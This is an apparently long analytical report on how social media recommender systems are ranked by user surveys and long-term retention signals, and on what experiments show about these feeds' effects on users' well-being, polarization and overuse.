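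One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. They are poor for guessing what one person thinks of one video, but more useful for choosing among thousands. If predictions and answers follow a joint normal distribution, the top 1% of videos by prediction would be about 0.53 standard deviations better than average, and roughly 70% of them would be better than the typical video. In a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts.

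The wording of the question also affects the answers. Platforms have often got different results from asking users whether a post made them angry than from asking whether it would anger others. Several platforms also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, since even a mildly amusing clip may be worth 20 seconds. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". High ratings are also a problem for valued watchtime, which is close to ordinary watch time if nearly every video gets four or five stars.

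A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it expects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have tried different wordings to find ones that agree with their existing measures of quality, and they can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "Is this good for the world?" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. The question may well have improved the feed, but if their account is right, the survey was partly a way to carry out a decision the company had already made.

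### Survey-trained systems at Meta and Kuaishou

In January 2026, Meta described the survey model it uses for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Users in randomly chosen sessions rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta converts each rating to a yes or no, weights the responses to correct for non-response, and trains a small model to predict them from the main ranking system's existing predictions. It gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the predictions before ranking, to find candidate videos.

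| Test on held-back answers | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos predicted to match that did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were good matches. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's older rule, which was based on engagement signals. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as good matches are not.

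*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's system, which uses a more direct question: "Are you satisfied with this video?" People can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses videos that they quickly swipe away.

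Kuaishou uses questionnaire answers to train the ranking model itself. In ordinary training, the huge volume of clicks and viewing times would swamp these answers, so the engineers built a separate branch of the model that learns only from the questionnaire and cannot directly change the main model's parameters. Another step uses pairs of videos to train the main model to rank the one with the better answer higher. The system keeps learning as new answers arrive. When it ranks videos for users, it uses only the main model's output, which by then reflects some of what the questionnaire branch learned.

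Both companies ran A/B tests. Meta's covered more than 10 million users, and Kuaishou's ran for seven days in two parts of its service.

| Change compared with the existing system | Meta | Kuaishou, part 1 | Kuaishou, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratings or "satisfied" answers | +5.4% | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Low ratings or "dissatisfied" answers | −6.84% | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Total engagement (Meta) or watch time (Kuaishou) | +5.2% | +0.56% | +0.46% |
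| Retention | Improved, no figure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Users gave better answers, so the systems did what their designers intended. But both companies also counted higher engagement and retention as success. Meta describes retention as a top-level measure and says each use of the survey model improved it. Li and colleagues treat the rise in watch time as a sign of lasting value to users. A one-week test can't establish that, because videos that are harder to stop watching would also raise watch time.

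Neither set of results shows what happens when satisfaction and engagement conflict. Kuaishou checked its questionnaire by confirming that people engage more with videos they call satisfying. That is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but the questionnaire is most useful when answers and behaviour disagree. Meta's question is also limited because a video can match someone's interests without being good for them. A person trying to stop gambling might truthfully say that a poker video matches their interests very well. Bakhshi and colleagues used a question closer to the company's own goal, asking people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen.

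### Twitter's ranking against what users say they want

The most informative outside test of how engagement and stated preference differ is an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

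The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the time-ordered feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
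| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking therefore did slightly better than a time-ordered feed at showing people what they said they wanted, but it did worse on political tweets. Both feeds reflect whom a person follows, so the choice of accounts alone can't explain the extra anger. The effects on what tweets contained were mostly larger than the effects on readers. Readers reported their feelings right away, so the audit doesn't show whether any of these effects lasted.

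The researchers then built a third feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and fewer partisan tweets. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so people may have wanted agreement as much as civility.

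It is hard to say how this approach would work on a real platform. The researchers chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been rare. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell much further and the feed did not become more one-sided. They also ranked tweets by people's actual answers, whereas a platform would mostly have to use predictions, which are much less accurate. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

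A later audit suggests one way that users' engagement can differ from their stated preferences. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that X's feed amplified engaging posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats tended to reply to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm could have learned from those replies to show them more such posts. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers have not yet tested it experimentally.

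### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Even a system that predicted satisfaction perfectly could recommend false videos. Goodrow noted that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2017, YouTube executives had already acknowledged that the system would recommend a video about a faked moon landing more widely if users rated it among the best they had watched that week. Those ratings would be honest, and the viewers might still agree with them a year later.

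According to Goodrow, surveys show that a very small share of viewers find such material satisfying. A ranking that was the same for everyone would therefore place these videos low. But a personalized system predicts each viewer's satisfaction, so it could identify the people who like these videos and recommend more of them to those people.

YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and trains a model to apply their judgements across the site. It began demoting what it calls borderline content in 2019. In the United States, the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. The evaluators' judgements can override clicks, watch time and survey answers. People can dispute these judgements, and Goodrow gave the lack of a clear consensus about misinformation as one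 reason for demoting the videos instead of removing them.

Ratings of single videos can also fail to capture regret about a whole evening of watching. Someone could give five stars to each of forty videos and still regret staying up until three in the morning to watch them. All of that time would count as valued watchtime, and evaluators checking the videos for accuracy would have no reason to demote them.

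## Can a platform steer by effects that take months to appear?

An effect measured in a test of one or two weeks can reverse over a longer period. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads. Cunningham and colleagues report from internal documents that after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Facebook could reasonably have concluded from the one-month figures alone that its quality terms reduced activity.

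YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Both accounts of this come from Goodrow. In the first, published in a 2017 book, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group. In the second, his 2021 post for YouTube, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and he doesn't mention a dip. The two accounts seem to describe the same change. If so, the later one makes the decision look easy because it omits at least three weeks of bad results that the company waited through. If the 0.5% gain is an average over the whole period, the gain in the later weeks must have been well above 0.5% to make up for the early loss.

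Neither case has a tested explanation. People may have learned that the feed had become more worth opening, or less, but the published figures don't show this directly. Google's work on ads provides better evidence of this kind of learning.

### How Google measured ad blindness

People who keep seeing poor ads become less willing to click on any ads, which Google calls "ads blindness". Good ads can have the reverse effect, called "sightedness". Both are hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test, even a long one. If one group sees more ads for three months, its clicks in the third month reflect both the extra ads shown then and what its members have learned since the start. The immediate effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of learning.

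Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure long-term effects. One is to show both groups the same ads at the end of the test. Any difference in how often they click must then come from what they saw earlier. This works well but takes months.

The other method produces a measurement every day. Each morning, Google picks a new random set of browsers that normally get the old version and shows them the new one for that day only. It compares them with the group that has had the new version all along. Both groups see the same kind of results page that day, so, again, a difference in clicking reflects past experience.

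For ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, the team found that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along exponential curves with a shared learning rate. An invented example shows what this can do to a short test. Suppose that showing more ads raises clicks by 10% on the first day, but willingness to click eventually falls by 15%, with about 63% of the fall in the first 30 days. Clicks on day t, as a multiple of the old level, are then:

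1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/30))]

| Day | Willingness to click | Total ad clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | +10% |
| 14 | −5.6% | +3.8% |
| 28 | −9.1% | 0% |
| 90 | −14.3% | −5.7% |
| Eventually | −15% | −6.5% |

A two-week test would end with clicks still up by almost 4%, and the company would probably launch the change.

Google acted on its measurements in 2011 by changing the formula that decides which search ads appear and in what order, so that it counted the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the learning to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were.

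Google's experiments track browsers through cookies, which people can delete, so browsers whose cookies last for three months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think it unlikely that this explains their results, because ad quality predicted the learned effects and there is no reason why it should predict a distortion caused by cookies. They also ran other checks, such as whether stronger versions of a change had stronger effects. A more serious limit is that they had few data points for their predictive model, because each long study supplied just one. They also found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

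### Fewer notifications

Facebook's data scientists had a similar experience with notifications, according to a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They sent one group of users only the few most relevant notifications, such as those a model predicted users would rate 5 out of 5. Visits fell, but the team had a hunch that more satisfied users would end up using Facebook more, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Usage gradually recovered and eventually passed that of people who got the usual number of notifications. The team's explanation was that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often on their own.

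The post recommends sending fewer notifications to improve both satisfaction and usage, though the quoted part doesn't give the size of either gain. Throughout the early months, the data supported going back to more notifications, so the result depended heavily on someone being willing to wait.

Click rates can also mislead a company about who needs a notification. Meta (2022) found that when Instagram sent its daily digest to the people most likely to click on it, the click rate rose, but much of the digest went to active users. Many of them would have seen the same stories anyway. Instagram could send them fewer notifications, but some may have been active because of the notifications. To identify those people, it had to estimate what each person would do without a notification, which click records don't contain.

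### Predicting the late result from early data

A company that tests thousands of changes can't run each test for a year, but it can predict the long-term outcome from an early measurement, called a surrogate. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, describes a simple version called an autosurrogate. The company takes the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and uses the result to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. A more elaborate method, the surrogate index, combines one or more early measurements with facts about the users.

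Netflix tested this approach on 200 of its past A/B tests, which included 1,098 versions in total, by predicting the effect at day 63 from the first 14 days (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*). The statistical conclusions agreed with the directly measured ones about 95% of the time, which suggests that reversals as clear as Facebook's and YouTube's are not the norm. But among versions with a clear gain at day 63, the kind a company would launch, the early prediction identified only 65% to 79%. Much of the 95% agreement therefore comes from versions that had no clear gain. Day 63 is also fairly early compared with Facebook's quality terms, for which the published figures are for one month and two years.

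A surrogate is valid if a change affects the late outcome only by way of the surrogate, and if the link between them is causal and stays the same for new changes. In symbols:

Late effect = b × (effect on surrogate) + (effect by other routes)

The prediction uses only the first term, with b taken from past data. Suppose a company finds that for every 1% rise in the number of posts people save, they are active on 0.5% more days six months later. It then tests a new feed that raises saves by 2%, and predicts a 1.0% gain in active days. The table gives three invented outcomes.

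| What is really going on | True b | Other routes | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is valid | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| Keen users save more and also stay longer | 0.2 | 0 | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| The new feed also does harm | 0.5 | −1.8% | +1.0% | −0.8% |

In the last row, the new feed is full of recipes and home repairs that people like to save, but these crowd out posts from friends. People who came for their friends gradually leave, reducing activity by 1.8%. All three rows look identical during the test. A larger test wouldn't distinguish them, because it would only measure the 2% rise in saves more precisely.

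Estimating b is itself difficult. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments give an unbiased estimate, but a platform would need many large, long ones and can try only a few of the possible weights in its ranking formula. Ordinary usage records give a much more precise estimate, but hidden differences between users distort it. They found no consensus on how to handle this, but staff at the platforms tended to agree that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, predict retention better than easy ones do.

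*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) says that a surrogate should respond more clearly to recommendations than the late outcome does, and that raising the surrogate should improve that outcome. A company can check the first requirement within weeks, but checking the second takes as long as the outcome takes to appear.

### Google's rewards for variety and return visits

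Wang, Sharma and their co-authors, all at Google, studied an unnamed recommendation service with billions of users. They followed 2 million people who rarely used it, and only about 2.3% became frequent users over five months. In a longer sample, the switch took a median of 14 weeks. A system that learned directly from this outcome would have very few successes to learn from, and each would come after hundreds of recommendations.

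The researchers therefore looked for early habits that distinguished the 2.3%. They trained a model on the first four weeks of behaviour to predict who would be a frequent user at the end of 20 weeks. Given one person who became a frequent user and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people with similar activity at the start, this fell to between 57% and 63%. The most useful predictors were the variety of topics people consumed and how soon they came back to the homepage.

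They then put each sign into the training of the live recommender. Variety is the entropy of a person's recent topics, D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of items on topic i. The new reward for an item that someone consumes is:

Usual reward × exp[5 × (D after − D before)]

Someone who has recently watched eight football videos and two cooking videos has a D of 0.50, if each video belongs to one topic. Watching a jazz video would raise D to 0.76 and multiply the reward by about 3.7. Watching another football video would lower D to 0.47 and multiply the reward by 0.88. If the person skips the jazz video, the reward is zero, so the system can't gain by recommending random topics the person doesn't watch.

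The homepage reward multiplied an item's usual reward by 11 if the person consumed the item and soon returned to the homepage for something else that held their attention. In live A/B tests, both this reward and the variety reward increased how often people visited. The gains from the variety reward grew as the test went on, while those from the homepage reward came mostly from people who had rarely used the service.

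The live tests are much stronger evidence than the model. Although Wang and colleagues suggest that a sign that predicts frequent use in many different samples is more likely to be a cause of it, a taste for variety could just be typical of people who would have become keen users anyway. Randomly changing the recommendations avoids this problem. Even so, the variety test used another proxy for long-term visiting, because the people in it had not had five months to change.

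### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta tried to get a signal closer to retention by asking people in a survey whether they expected to come back for similar posts. Bakhshi and colleagues call the answer "Retentive Relevance". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether these helped predict who would return to watch videos the next day.

A model with detailed records of people's behaviour predicted whether they would return with 78% accuracy. Adding the answer about a single video raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and to a question about matching interests made no significant difference. Knowing whether people felt a video was worthwhile therefore added almost nothing to Meta's ability to predict their return, which is evidence against treating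 the two as the same thing.

A user's answer can predict their return even if the video didn't cause it. Someone who already loves the app will probably say they are very likely to return, whatever they just watched. Meta's ranking also has to rely on predicted answers, which come from behavioural data the company already had. The increase from 78% to 83% came from real answers and doesn't carry over to predicted ones.

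In the ranking system, a video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and a penalty if it is below 38%. Videos in between keep their original score. Meta A/B tested this for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Videos skipped | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
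| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Complaints fell clearly, so people probably found the feed less annoying. The gain in sessions is only just distinguishable from zero. It could still be worth having on a platform of Meta's size, but it is a two-week result for a measure whose full title includes "Long-Term User Value". Bakhshi and colleagues use the more careful phrase "short-horizon retention outcomes" in the abstract of the version they published in May 2026.

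### Pinterest's downstream rewards

People use Pinterest to collect images, called Pins, for purposes such as planning a wedding or redecorating a room. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for surrogates in the behaviour of users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these users were active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers screened roughly a thousand candidate signals from the day between the two-week periods.

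Several signals changed sign depending on how the researchers counted them. Days with many clicks on Pins seemed to predict more use later. But people who see more Pins do more of everything. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins seen and compared the result with the person's own recent average, more clicking predicted less use later. Looking briefly at many different topics showed the same reversal. Saving Pins and exploring topics in depth predicted more use by both measures. Google's reward for variety might therefore not work on a site like Pinterest, at least without some way to separate real interest from restless browsing.

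Pinterest built three rewards from this. The first credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with less credit for later ones. The second penalizes Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. The third favours Pins that people engage with outside their established interests. The company tested each reward on its home feed for about a month, and counted a session as successful if the person did something such as opening a Pin, saving one or searching.

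| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

Rewarding deeper sessions also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. The effects are small but larger than Meta's, and Pinterest found similar ones when it extended the method to search, related Pins and notifications.

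The penalty for abandoned Pins went wrong at first, much as the invented recipe feed did. The original version counted a Pin as abandoned if any user closed it within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, and Pinterest launched the penalty. The team kept measuring and found that retention and engagement were falling among users outside the core group. The change had led people from the home feed to related Pins but taken activity away from other parts of the site. The one-second cutoff was also wrong for less regular users, who often went on to do something useful after looking at a Pin for less than a second.

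Wang and colleagues at Pinterest fixed this by lowering the cutoff to half a second for those users, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both groups. They caught the problem because they kept measuring after a launch that looked successful and separately examined the less active users, whose loss did not show in the average over all users.

### Does coming back mean that people are better off?

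Apart from the one in Google's ad study, these systems all predict or reward return visits and activity. Platforms have a reason to see these as evidence of value, because opening an app is an active choice that people often make in a calmer moment than the choice to watch one more clip. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who expects to regret using the platform stays away. Facebook's notification team relied on a similar idea when it kept its experiment running, and Wang and colleagues at Google wrote that they "imagine" people will return more often as their experience improves. Both teams assume that return visits reflect value. This assumption is plausible for many products, and it is also convenient for companies that earn money from visits.

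The main objection is that people also return for other reasons. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people came back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A parent whose child's football club posts its schedule only on Facebook will open Facebook every week, however bad the feed is.

In their own surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, Zou and colleagues found that users often carry on with a video or product page after realizing they don't want it, and feel frustrated about the wasted time. The researchers call this tolerance. When a video platform stopped treating tolerance as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. In this case, respecting people's time and bringing them back went together. But the researchers also judged their remedy by retention, so the test couldn't have identified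 one that saved people time but led them to visit less.

A two-year test of activity still misses any harm that doesn't reduce use, as does a longer training horizon. Google could detect ad blindness because annoyed people stopped clicking, and Facebook could tell that its quality terms helped because users whose feeds lacked them became less active. If a feed builds a habit, a longer test may even make the feed look better.

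A long-running holdout group can be used to measure more than activity, however, if someone surveys its members. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on whether ads make users worse off. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's 2018 finding that its "meaningful social interactions" ranking made no difference to general well-being came from a survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout. If half of those people were in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. It could still have missed a larger effect on a small minority.

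## How was harm to users of feeds found, and how large is it?

A platform that tracks only activity can't detect harm to people who keep using it. Outside researchers have looked for this harm by paying people to stay away from a platform and by changing what people see there. Companies have also surveyed their own users, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of the results public. The best experiments have found small effects on the average adult, but they don't rule out larger effects on some people.

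### Paying people to stay away

Comparing heavy users with light ones is a poor way to measure harm, because people who are already unhappy may use social media more. Random assignment avoids this problem.

The largest experiment of this kind took place before the 2020 US election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 each to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone took part in a study that involved quitting. Before and afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Meta employees helped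 run the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

| Effect of staying away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Where the middle user would move, from the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Time on the platform | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
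| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No clear change |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it misses the researchers' significance threshold after they correct for the study's many outcomes. Both effects are small. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had roughly 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram 15%. An earlier four-week experiment by some of the same researchers, with fewer than 2,000 Facebook users, found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on a broader index.

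People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly moved to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with the other apps people use on their phones, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. If all these feeds were equally harmful, leaving one would hardly help, even if the harm were large.

The average also combines people who responded differently. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups differ is borderline, so the result for young women is worth following up but not established. Heavier users did not clearly benefit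 more than lighter ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm simply rises with time spent.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the experiment. Those who took part were willing to quit for $25 a week, which probably excludes many of the people most attached to the platform. They also knew what the study was about, which may have affected how they said they felt. Nobody under 18 took part, so the results can't settle the debate about harm to children.

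### How much of their use do people regret?

People can use an app more than they want to without feeling noticeably unhappy. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this overuse among about 2,000 American adults in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They define addiction in economic terms, not as a medical diagnosis. Their definition combines habit formation, in which using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, with self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

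Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. They had no financial incentive to set limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group as a whole spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the apps.

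To measure habit, the researchers separately chose a random group and paid its members $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than it would have been, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite well. But they hardly cut back in the weeks before the payments began, although doing so would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn.

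Habit worsens the effects of poor self-control, because an evening of unplanned scrolling makes the next one more likely. The researchers' model predicts that without self-control problems, people would eventually spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction of 31%. About 22 of those minutes correspond to the direct effect of the limits, and the other 26 come from weaker habits. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), rounds the reduction to about a third of social media use. This figure is a share of time, not the share of users who are addicted.

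The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, but the 48 depend on the model's assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to them. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the researchers guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. They suspect that a limit tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

Both groups were less likely to report losing sleep to their phones, using them mindlessly or having trouble putting them down. Those who received payments also found it easier to concentrate. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. Participants were nevertheless willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. That people would pay to restrict their own use is some of the best evidence against treating every minute of it as a considered choice.

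### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

Even people with perfect self-control might use a platform that makes them worse off, if being the only one to leave would be even worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks in different circumstances. The students' answers could affect what they received and whether they had to deactivate their accounts, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

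| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| I leave, and the other students taking part have been asked to leave for pay | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All the students taking part leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user by the usual economic measure (first row). But that measure compares using TikTok with being one of the few people who don't. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, using it along with everybody else is worth −$24 to the average user, and staying off while everybody else uses it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. The average user therefore gains $55 by joining but would be better off if the app disappeared from campus. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they used the platform, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

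About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. Other people's use also affects students who don't use TikTok, and including them raises the average payment for a TikTok-free campus from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

To test whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can enjoy without leaving anybody out. Students still wanted substantial payments to have everyone give those up. Selective participation is a more serious concern. Only 57% of students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and students who were fond of the apps may have been more likely to drop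 out. Students also based their valuations on what they expected a campus without the app to be like, and nobody has yet measured whether they would be happier on one.

### Changing the feed instead of removing it

Quitting a platform removes everything it offers, including messages from friends and news of local events, so studies in which people quit can't show whether the ranking causes any harm. In ranking experiments, people stay on the platform and researchers change only what they see.

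These experiments have found little effect on general well-being, typically less than 0.05 standard deviations. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people after its 2018 ranking change found none. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test in which Instagram hid the number of likes on posts. Reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but there was no effect on general well-being.

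Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general well-being. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise well-being in general. This makes sense because a ranking change directly affects what appears in the feed but only indirectly affects the rest of a person's life.

The most ambitious independent test of different rankings is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X without the companies' involvement, and ran it from September 2024 to February 2025. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives:

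- One promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- One added news from 95 outlets with a range of political views.

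The researchers had decided in advance to combine the five groups and compare them with the normal ranking.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Polarization (dislike of the other party compared with one's own) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations worse |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
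| Well-being | No significant change |

The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The result is only just statistically significant, and with ten main outcomes a chance finding would not be very surprising. But the estimates showed a smaller gap for all five rankings, and an earlier browser experiment on X found a reduction of 2.1 points, which both make a real effect more likely.

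The paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but time spent fell on two of the three platforms. It rose on X, where outsiders using a browser extension reranked the feed and also made users less hostile. This suggests that X had not already found the ranking that keeps people there longest.

Users' experiences declined most clearly when the new feeds added news and posts that challenged stereotypes. The project's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more about the other side may be unpleasant even when it reduces hostility. If so, a feed tuned to what users like would tend to remove such posts, and a company would have to choose between its users' enjoyment and less political hostility.

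The well-being result is weaker evidence than the length of the study suggests. Participants reported how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, but only 3,739 people completed the final survey. A simple comparison of their answers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers also used each person's earlier answers, which made the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. In addition, the researchers could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

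### How a small average can hide large effects

An average effect depends on how many people a change affects as well as on how much it affects them:

Average effect = share of people affected × effect on each of them

| Share of users affected | Effect on each, in standard deviations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Comparing averages can't distinguish between these cases. The first hardly matters to anyone. In the third, the effect on each affected person is nearly four times the average effect of psychological treatment, and a platform with two billion users would have 40 million such people. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. A feed might make one teenager feel less alone and another ashamed of her body.

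Experiments need far fewer people if researchers can identify vulnerable users in advance. In the second case, an experiment on all users would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while one on only the vulnerable 10% would need about 390 per group. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most people but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. They also cite work on a YouTube recommender designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

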